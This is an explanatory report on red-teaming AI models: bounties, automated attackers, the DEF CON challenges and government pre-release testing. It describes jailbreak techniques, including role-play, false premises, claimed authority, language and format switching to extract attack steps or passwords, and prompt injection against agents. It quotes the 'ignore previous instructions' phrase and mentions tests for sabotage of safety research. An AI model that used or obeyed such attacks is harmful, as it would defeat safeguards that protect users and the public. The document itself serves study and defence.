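A company can also offer money to anyone who breaks its safeguards. This way it pays mainly for success and attracts people it might never have thought to recruit. In February 2025 Anthropic put a prototype of new filters online and set the public an eight-level challenge to get answers to questions about chemical weapons. It reported that 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the task. Four, just over 1%, passed every level, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. In an earlier invitation-only round, 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the forbidden questions.

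These figures roughly indicate how much effort an attack takes, but a low success rate is only partly reassuring. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and a released model attracts far more than 339 potential attackers. For example, an OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-5 had undergone about 5,000 hours of internal and external red-teaming, according to SC Media, yet at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken it.

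Contests can be much larger. In 2025 Gray Swan ran one against 22 AI agents, models that can use tools and take actions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) places it among exercises with at least 1,000 participants. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, made an agent break its rules. That 3% is a share of attacks, so it can't be compared with the 1% of people who beat Anthropic's filters.

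Developers can reuse successful attacks, as they do experts' prompts. For Astra, Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Contestants wrote these attacks to win, so they are a harder test than prompts written for a checklist. They become less informative over time because developers can train new models to resist them.

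A bounty's rules determine what the company learns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five of its biology safety questions with a single prompt, without triggering moderation. Participants had to be invited or apply, and they could attack the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. This narrow target makes the result easy to verify, but someone who finds a different weakness may earn little or nothing. OpenAI also runs a broader bounty for safety problems. SecurityWeek reports that it pays up to $7,500, at the company's discretion, for a serious flaw that the finder can reproduce consistently.

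A contest held after release can't inform the decision to release. OpenAI launched a $500,000 red-teaming challenge in August 2025 alongside its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) reports that a well-known jailbreaker announced success the next day. OpenAI could use such findings to improve its next models, but it couldn't fix the copies that people had already downloaded.

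### How automation changed the experts' task

In automated red-teaming, one model writes attacks on another, and usually a program or a third model checks whether they worked. Until recently these systems were a poor substitute for people. In 2024 OpenAI observed that they tended to either repeat known attacks or produce new ones that failed. Its researchers therefore trained an attacking model and rewarded it both for succeeding and for differing from its past attempts.

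By 2026 OpenAI was using a much stronger attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned by playing against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and still completed their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

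OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers in a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%. This is strong evidence that automation can beat people at prompt injection, where the attacker has a clear goal and a computer can check whether it was achieved. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-Red could recognise a subtle error in a virology protocol or a new way for a chatbot to harm a child. gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* adds that attacks spread over several messages or delivered through images still require people.

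Automated testing also runs at a far larger scale than experts could manage by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That is about 80 years of continuous work for one A100, the chip OpenAI uses as its unit. OpenAI can also give its automated attackers access that it rarely gives outsiders. For Astra, much of the internal red-teaming used the model's private reasoning and the confidential rules behind its safeguards.

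Experts now have less reason to spend hours trying variations of a prompt. They are more useful at the start, for deciding what counts as dangerous. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) argued that specialists in each field must supply the first examples and principles, because an automated tool has nothing to build on in a new area. OpenAI used experts this way for Astra. It surveyed 14 of them to help set the scores on certain biology tests that should cause concern, and brought 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders together for two days to discuss which steps towards a biological weapon a future model might make easier.

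Experts also have to interpret the results. On a test of evading biosecurity screening, a helpful-only version of Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's specialists examined the answer and had doubts about its efficiency and reliability, and they couldn't say whether it would work in practice. A company that relied on the score alone might have overestimated the danger. This kind of judgement becomes harder to find as models improve, because fewer people can tell an excellent answer from a plausible mistake.

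### The developer's control over the exercise

Critics object that the developer chooses both the testers and the questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the results of expert red-teaming depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they receive. The developer's choices can distort the results even if it isn't trying to hide anything, because staff who haven't thought of a danger may not recruit anyone who would recognise it.

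OpenAI replies that its staff know the model best at first, and that outsiders can then change the focus. That is a reasonable way to start, and open-ended instructions let experts follow unexpected leads, but only invited experts can contribute. Ahmad and colleagues partly concede the point by writing that red-teaming should be combined with "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Bounties widen the choice of testers, though the company still sets the rules.

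Another weakness of a standing network is that most members are idle most of the time. Someone who spends five hours a year on OpenAI's models has little chance to learn how they fail, and may miss the launches where her knowledge would have helped. OpenAI argues that each project needs different expertise and that later campaigns should bring in new perspectives. It also planned to let members exchange findings between campaigns. For a rare speciality, a few well-chosen hours may be enough. Attacking safeguards takes more practice, which helps explain why OpenAI values long relationships with specialist firms. Those firms have their own conflict of interest because they want the next contract, but a firm that never finds problems will also struggle to sell its services.

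The most serious criticism is that the public usually learns what recruited experts found only from the developer's summary. OpenAI reports that the four private organisations found no jailbreaks in Astra that met its criteria. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model capable of doing the task. The second condition makes sense, since a criminal has little use for an attack that leaves the model unable to do the task. But readers don't learn how many attacks fell just short, or whether the testers agreed with the criteria.

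Developers have a good reason to withhold some of this, because people could use a published jailbreak to misuse the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* accepts that secrecy may reduce this danger, but adds that it makes the quality of the work harder for others to verify. Companies could disclose more without publishing any attacks. Ahmad and colleagues suggest disclosing which versions people tested and when, what they looked for, their backgrounds and which findings influenced decisions. A developer could also publish how many problems testers reported at each severity level and how many it had fixed by release.

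## Public red-teaming at DEF CON

DEF CON is a hacker conference held in Las Vegas every August. In 2023 it hosted the Generative Red Team Challenge, in which 2,244 people spent two and a half days trying to make language models from eight AI companies misbehave. Anyone at the conference could queue to take part. Most of the models were already on the market, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, so the challenge was external testing but not pre-deployment testing.

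### How the 2023 challenge worked

The idea came from Sven Cattell, a mathematician who founded the AI Village, the part of DEF CON devoted to AI security. In 2022 he had let visitors try to break image generators, and one visitor typed "good nurses" and got a sexual picture. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, Cattell treats this as typical of the biggest risk from generative AI, which is that a harmless request can produce something harmful.

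A few companies were interested in a larger event until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People then began posting its worst answers online, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff expected more of the same from the hackers. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel. Austin Carson, founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, revived the plan with a trial for 30 students at the South by Southwest festival in March, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave its support. Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI had agreed to take part by the time the event was announced on 4 May. Cohere and Meta followed. Microsoft, which had its own experienced red team, also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

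During the negotiations, the organisers agreed to conceal which model was which and to withhold the findings for six months. Cattell told CyberScoop that the agreements were more restrictive than he would have liked.

Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, led the design of the 21 tasks, with advice from the White House science office. The tasks followed the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so they dealt mostly with false information, privacy and discrimination. None concerned biological weapons, although the White House commitments announced a few weeks earlier had put those near the top of their list of risks.

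Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Participants picked a task, chatted with an unnamed model and submitted the conversation if they thought they had succeeded. Judges then decided whether to award the points. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) reports that getting a model to make false claims about a political figure earned 20 points, and getting it to show bias against a group earned 50. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

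### What the participants got the models to do

*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' first data release, reports that participants and models exchanged 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these conversations and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%, though the organisers' summary gives an acceptance rate of 45.39%.

The organisers published a transparency report in 2024. The table combines the report's acceptance rates, as ITPro Today reported them, with the number of conversations about each task in the first data release.

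| Task | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invent a geographical feature | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number, or grant administrator rights | 3,728 (two tasks) | More than half |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
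| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These percentages measure how often the judges agreed with participants, who submitted a conversation only when they believed that the model had failed. The 76% figure therefore means that the judges upheld about three in four claims of a wrong calculation, not that the chatbots got three in four calculations wrong. A low percentage may mean that the model resisted well or that the judges disagreed with participants about what counted as a failure.

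The judges sometimes disagreed with each other too. One participant got a model to state that doctors have more value than people in other professions. CyberScoop reports that some judges took this as a comment on the profession's usefulness, while Chowdhury thought the model was ranking people, since who gets to become a doctor is not random. Cattell had a similar problem at a trial at Howard University in July, where he lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions. He concluded that one person could sort submissions but final grades needed more than one.

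The best-known technique, telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, was the least effective, failing in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a false assumption worked much better. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when one participant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest, the chatbot discussed the country's large reserves of high-quality ore.

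Accounts differ on how well role-play worked. ITPro Today reports that the models mostly resisted familiar tricks, such as a request to act as an evil twin or a kindly grandmother. The report's summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role-play and story-writing among the successful strategies. Both accounts can be true if companies had trained their models against published prompts but not against new ones. One student asked a model to play an actor playing Hitler in a musical, and the model wrote a love song about the Holocaust.

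Participants could also mislead a model by claiming authority they didn't have. One claimed a doctorate in history and insisted on a false version of the facts until the model agreed that the First Amendment includes a "right to violence". Ordinary users do something similar by accident when they state an opinion before asking a question. Chowdhury therefore argued that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm what a user already believes.

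### Why the results don't give a failure rate

Researchers would need a sample of ordinary use to measure how often users encounter these failures. The DEF CON participants had chosen to attend a hacker conference and were trying to make the models fail. The organisers widened the group by bringing in 220 students, many from community colleges, and more than 60 residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa. This added a greater range of ideas but didn't make the participants representative of the public.

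The scoring also influenced what people tried. Participants had 50 minutes and could see a leaderboard, so it made sense to collect quick points. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, about twelve times as many as the task on inconsistent treatment of majority and minority groups, which required participants to set up a comparison. Some of the difference may come from people retrying a task, but the data are thinnest on some of the subtler harms. Cattell later advised organisers to limit the number of messages in easy tasks. If participants get only one message per attempt, they have to think of different approaches instead of pressing the model in a single conversation until it complies.

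The number of conversations does not equal the number of attacks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a manual check of conversations from two DEF CON challenges and a chat-sharing site. Most were not attempts to get past safeguards. People were asking general-knowledge questions or finding out what the system could do, probably in preparation for an attack.

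Readers can't use the data to compare companies either, because the published conversations don't identify the developer and the models weren't equivalent. OODA Loop quotes the transparency report as saying that some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. Average results across these models therefore don't describe any product that people could use.

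### The 2024 challenge

Cattell's team changed the format completely for the second challenge, in August 2024. AI Village pointed out in its announcement that a developer can dismiss a single bad answer as statistically irrelevant, so participants would now have to show that the model tended to fail.

Participants all attacked OLMo, a model that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI had published openly. A second model, WildGuard, filtered harmful requests and answers. The organisers wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims, such as that the system would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A "flaw" was any behaviour outside the intent and scope described in the card. This definition is broader than the usual idea of a security vulnerability because it includes behaviour that causes harm without an attack, such as inventing a court case that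 a lawyer then relies on.

Staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation, played the part of the vendor, the company responsible for the model. They were on site for two days and assessed whether the problem in each report was important, supported by the evidence and inconsistent with the model card. They paid a bounty for any report that led them to change the card. Participants could appeal to independent experts.

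*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes the event from the vendor's side. The 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 pool. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives a slightly higher total payout of $7,850, shared among 48 people.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single report. He first earned a small bounty for an ordinary jailbreak, in which he asked in Japanese how to carry out an attack with Botox, had the model format the steps as a computer program and then requested the answer in Korean. After talking to an organiser, he realised that the real target was the model card, which didn't cover legal advice. He asked OLMo to summarise laws that didn't exist, such as an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, and it invented their contents. The panel liked his first eight prompts but wanted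 20. After he supplied the rest, the panel added a warning to the card that the model was not a substitute for a qualified professional.

### What the judges learned

Like Shea-Blymyer, most participants started by submitting single prompts that got past the filter. The panel sent most of these back, which annoyed one security engineer who had submitted several. To keep people interested, the panel introduced $50 payments for striking individual examples and reserved $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, so the panel stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. This annoyed the engineer again, but he learned to build a statistical case and won $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early payments. They recommend rewarding single examples,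 within limits, while designing the process around systematic flaws.

The panel compares each decision to a small peer review. It kept the workload manageable by running quick checks first and reading closely only the reports that passed. Because the platform logged every prompt and answer, the judges could check whether someone had hidden failed attempts, and spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. Participants had no tool for labelling answers as safe or unsafe. The panel thought one would be the most valuable addition, since automated scoring had confused people more than it helped.

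Some judgements required knowledge that computer scientists usually lack. The panel could consult legal experts, and it had to work out whether particular chemical formulas were dangerous. It also struggled with foreign languages, and on the second day the organisers required reports in English. This rule was practical for a weekend, but it excluded the kind of weakness Shea-Blymyer had just used. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company unable to judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it.

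The panel also found that it had made a mistake in the event's setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent the request to OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, and many of the reports reflected it directly or indirectly. A flaw report can therefore correctly describe a product's failure but attribute it to the wrong component. Outsiders are unlikely to identify the right one unless the developer explains how the parts fit together.

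### What a crowd can add

The organisers' main argument for public events is that a company's own testers are too few and too alike. Carson pointed out that people with different backgrounds reason and use language differently, which matters when attacks consist of words. A doctoral student at the 2023 event tried the same prompts in English and his native German, and found that the models stated falsehoods more confidently in German. Companies accepted part of this argument. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that red-teaming at scale was something a company "just can't do internally".

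There is also a political argument for public red-teaming. The 2023 transparency report objects that closed testing lets a model's creators both define what counts as a problem and check for it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) presents public exercises as a way to make people aware of how these systems fail and to put communities' concerns first. An event can achieve these aims even if it finds nothing the developers didn't already know.

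The 2023 challenge has a poor record of finding new flaws. Later that August, Alan Mislove of the White House science office wrote that it had shown how outside red-teaming could identify novel risks, although analysis of the results had barely begun. But the organisers later wrote in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* that the 2023 format did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws or to insights into improving models. They credit the 2024 format with finding novel failures, but say that the findings from both years were hard for vendors to use at scale. Their verdict on the 2023 challenge deserves more weight than the early praise because they had good reason to defend the event.

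Security researchers object more broadly that a collection of great hacks has not made systems secure, and that developers must first define what a model is supposed to do. DEF CON's own almanack printed this objection under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Cattell agrees with much of it. After running both challenges, he wrote that the public can't properly red-team a model while its documentation is fragmented and the evaluations behind it are inadequate. He would leave the details of pre-release testing to the company and focus regulation on what happens when someone reports a flaw, as US law does for critical medical devices.

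His proposal makes sense for flaws that people can find and fix after release. It is less convincing for a model that might help someone make a weapon, because the first person to find that flaw may not report it. Public challenges have mostly avoided such dangers, so they offer little evidence about how well a crowd would find them.

### Fixes, data and later events

The companies promised in 2023 to use the results to make their models safer. The organisers name no resulting fixes in their accounts, and the promise is hard to check because the models were anonymous. The most tangible product was the dataset, which Humane Intelligence made available to researchers. By contrast, the 2024 panel changed OLMo's model card during the event and passed new jailbreaks to the people working on the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard. Having one named developer present evidently made reports easier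 to act on, although a warning on a model card protects only people who read it.

The 2024 reports also showed that some of the evaluations behind the model card gave false assurance. In May 2025, Cattell therefore announced a third challenge, in which participants would earn bounties for finding errors and gaps in the evaluations. It was planned for DEF CON that August, but the announcement later offered an online version "in about a month". AI Village still lists only the announcement on its page about the programme, with no results. Its 2026 conference had demonstrations, a hacking contest and a new poster track, for which it accepted 34 projects on the security of AI agents. These included attacks hidden in phone calls, Slack messages and product descriptions.

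Other organisers have since run public or semi-public exercises. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) worked with Humane Intelligence on a challenge that tested models for harmful stereotypes in English and Asian languages. *Event Report* (2024) presents the challenge as a response to the Western focus of most red-teaming. For a second challenge in January 2026, institutes in 14 countries nominated more than 80 experts, who tried to extract secret data from simulated applications, first in English and then in a regional language.

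IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) found that attacks exploiting the way a model breaks text into pieces succeeded in 22% of attempts in English and 53% in regional languages. A Cambodian team failed to get a password by asking for hints in English. They then wrote in Khmer that they were learning the language and wanted to know the word that solved the level, and the application told them. The prompts differed in more than language, so this example alone is weak evidence that language made the difference, and attacks based on social and cultural norms worked better in English (38% against 26%). Still, the English-only rule of 2024 would have hidden the weaknesses found in regional languages.

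Contests have also become better at comparing models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others, and the more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. Testers can therefore reuse the best attacks on models that didn't take part. CAISI and its British counterpart helped analyse the results with several of the developers. Cattell couldn't get that much cooperation on comparing models in 2023.

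### A shared way to report flaws

Software companies have decades of experience dealing with outsiders who find security holes. A finder normally tells the company first and publishes after it has had time to fix the problem, and each hole gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The 2024 challenge partly tested whether a modified version of this process could work for AI. McGregor and colleagues found security reporting a source of ideas but an imperfect fit, because "vulnerability" is not always a useful concept for systems whose output is partly random. They leave open what a company should disclose and how soon, and call for legal protection for independent testers.

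Three researchers from that study later worked on FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and found little consistency. OpenAI's form for security researchers had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know the companies' reporting channels existed, and someone who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models had to report it to each company separately.

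Finders using FLARE-AI answer a few questions about the type of flaw and then see only the fields that apply. They can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the organisations that helped develop the form, which improves its chances of adoption. The form can get the necessary details to the right people, but someone at each company still has to decide whether the report describes a real flaw. At DEF CON, a panel of specialists took two days to decide this for 200 reports, with most of the finders close enough to answer questions in person.

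## How the UK and US government institutes test unreleased models

Since 2023, the British and American governments have employed their own specialists to judge whether AI models are dangerous. *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024) describes the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) as the first state-backed organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI. AISI soon began testing unreleased models, mainly to learn whether they made it easier to attack computers or to develop chemical and biological weapons. It said this testing put into practice what companies had agreed at Bletchley Park.

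The US institute was also abbreviated AISI until it became CAISI, so joint reports call the two institutes US AISI and UK AISI. By October 2026 the US institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

### What the developers agreed to

The institutes test models under agreements with the developers. The US institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They covered both research and testing. That November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that their agreements with leading companies also enabled them to test models after release. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

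On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out the main terms. CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after release and do related research. The agreements support testing in classified environments and are flexible enough to adapt as AI advances. They also provide for sharing information, which should lead companies to improve their products voluntarily and keep the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition.

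CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on leading models that were still unreleased. The total appears to include tests done after release, so readers can't tell from it how many models the institute tested early enough to influence a launch. NIST didn't say how early a developer must hand over a model or what happens if the results are bad. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the testing standards were also unclear.

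The same article calls the agreements a significant reversal for an administration that had scrapped earlier security reviews of AI as too burdensome. The White House began to reconsider after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software vulnerabilities. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

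### How a test runs

The UK institute, AISI, can't test every model, so in its first year it concentrated on those likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. AISI says it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025.

The developer gives the institute access to a model for a limited period. NIST reports that developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The UK institute can also switch off some developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block help with hacking.

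Staff begin with a small set of practice tasks. They check the results by hand for faults in the set-up that make the model seem weaker than it is. During the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, the UK team found that one of its tools kept timing out. A model that fails for this reason scores zero, the same as one that cannot do the task. After fixing such problems, staff run the full set of tests, review the results and send their findings to the developer.

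US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes four techniques. In the simplest, the model answers questions, usually with a second model marking the answers and a person checking them. Scientists may also observe the model at work to learn where it does well or badly, and machine-learning experts attack its safeguards.

The fourth technique is the agent task, in which the model has to use software to achieve a goal. The institute's program sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with its next action, such as a command to run. The program runs the command in a sandbox, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. This continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit, which was 100 messages in the US hacking tests. Halving that limit would have lowered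 the upgraded Sonnet's success rate by less than 1%, so raising it would probably have made little difference.

The institutes gave each model ten attempts at a hacking task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called Pass@10. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a task once in every ten attempts on average has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of succeeding at least once in ten. The measure suits hacking because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't.

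Staff run the same tests on models that are already available, because a new model probably adds little danger if the public has had an equally capable one for months. In the joint tests, the institutes had tuned their Sonnet set-up to suit Anthropic's models. This made them less likely to miss an improvement but made the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair. Comparing each model with its recent predecessors can also make every release look like a small step, even when the steps add up to a large change over two years.

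### What a government can add

AISI argues that state-backed testers can use national security information that others don't have. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with helping the US institute on hacking, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with helping it on biology. The hacking specialists read records of the model's attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were and what the results meant for real attacks. In Britain, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, suggested additions to a set of questions about committing crimes and better wording for existing ones.

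CAISI now has a standing group for this purpose, the TRAINS Taskforce, with experts from several agencies. Secure facilities matter because a good test question about a weapon may contain classified information. A private firm without clearance cannot write such questions or grade the answers, since grading requires knowing the correct answer.

The public can't check tests that are kept secret. The UK institute withheld its biology findings from both joint reports, although it published its hacking scores in some detail.

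### The joint tests of late 2024

In late 2024, the institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both models are long out of date, but the institutes published enough about them to show how such tests work in practice. Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and results with the other. The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For Sonnet, the institutes also attacked the model's safeguards.

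The institutes used the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o as comparison models, and added the upgraded Sonnet when they tested o1. They did not run every comparison model on every test.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking at "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
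| UK: hacking at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of text. The US institute took its 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. The UK institute used 15 public challenges and 32 private ones, which were less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Its experts graded its challenges by the skill required, using levels such as "technical non-expert" (for example, a software engineer who knows little about security) and "apprentice" (someone who has worked in security for one to three years).

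The institutes published two scores for o1 at apprentice level: 36% in their summary and 46% in the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The Sonnet test had only 14 challenges at this level, so a gap of ten percentage points amounts to one or two challenges. The upgraded Sonnet's lead over its predecessor likewise amounts to a single challenge.

The US results were also uncertain. On average, 26.5% of the upgraded Sonnet's attempts succeeded, compared with 25.3% for the earlier Sonnet, and the standard error for each figure was more than six percentage points. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had solved.

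The upgraded Sonnet and its comparison models solved most of the challenges that the fastest human team had finished within 20 minutes, but none of the 16 that had taken that team more than 75 minutes.

The UK institute also studied how much human help the upgraded Sonnet needed when it failed, by giving it hints or correcting its actions partway through a task. In one difficult challenge, the model consistently found two of three vulnerabilities but couldn't exploit the hardest one, even with more hints. In another, staff gave it the right strategy and part of the code, but it still couldn't write a working attack. These results are more informative than a failing score alone because they suggest that an inexperienced attacker working with the model would have got stuck in the same places.

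In biology, the US institute used five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, and compared the models with people who had PhD-level expertise. The upgraded Sonnet did much worse than the experts at planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting protocols and reading scientific figures, and about as well at reading tables. It did slightly better than them on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use software for analysing them. Testing the model without this software would have missed an ability that anyone misusing the model could give it by installing the same software.

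Even a perfect score on these questions wouldn't have shown that the model could help someone make a weapon. The US institute pointed out that the questions concerned ordinary research and that a model can sometimes eliminate wrong answers without understanding the right one. It recommended studies in which people do laboratory work with and without AI, which would measure the model's effect directly but take far more time.

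To test AI development skills, the US institute had models improve the quality or speed of nine machine-learning programs. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, but its lead over the earlier version wasn't statistically significant. In the o1 test a month later, the best comparison model scored only 49%, even though the upgraded Sonnet was listed as one of the comparison models, so the institute had either changed the test or left Sonnet out of that part. Readers therefore can't compare scores from different reports, even when the test has the same name.

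The UK institute adapted just over half of its development and reasoning task types from METR. It admitted that, in the Sonnet test, staff hadn't run some tasks the intended number of times and may have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model.

The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The institutes worked around this by changing the prompts and helping the model recover from errors, but they warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher. The supplied version also lacked some of the protections planned for release.

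Both reports state that the results don't indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. The institutes had limited time, covered a few subjects and spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person to do it. They expected users to find ways to improve the models' performance. A developer that advertised such a test as government approval would be misrepresenting it.

### Faults in the safeguards

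The upgraded Sonnet's safeguards performed badly in 2024. Variants of publicly known jailbreaks got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category the US institute tested. The UK institute reused an attack it had developed against the earlier Sonnet, where it had succeeded on 98.7% of one set of harmful requests. The same attack, unchanged, worked on the new model for 77.8% of those requests on the first try and 97.8% within five tries.

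Another attack targeted the upgraded Sonnet as an agent with tools and raised the share of harmful tasks it complied with from 12.9% to 84.4%.

Some jailbreaks confuse a model so much that its answers are useless. To check for this, UK staff combined their main attack with harmless graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%. For each combination of model, dataset and attack with enough answers to sample, staff also read at least 80 chosen at random. They usually agreed with the automated marking more than 95% of the time. The results were therefore strong evidence about the safeguards built into the model, though they didn't measure other protections, such as monitoring accounts and banning users.

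In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic made repairs in response to the institutes' later findings. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent within one business day, while Anthropic eventually changed the architecture of its safeguards. Engineers can often close a security hole in ordinary software once they find it, but a jailbreak exploits what a model or filter has learned, so blocking one version may leave many similar ones.

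Some safeguards have become much harder to break. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of harmful request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. But the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. A safeguard that takes an expert days to break will still stop many people who would otherwise misuse a model.

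### From puzzles to simulated networks

Many of the tasks from 2024 soon became too easy for the models. In the UK institute's tests, the success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That year, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that could require up to ten years of experience.

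The UK's AISI found that the best models had become up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot biology lab work. It has also tested how models behave, such as whether they would sabotage safety research. The models in that work included an unreleased snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles, usually with one system to break into. A real attacker has to find a way into an organisation, move between its computers and keep going when something fails. The UK institute now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete many steps on its own. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview showed continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

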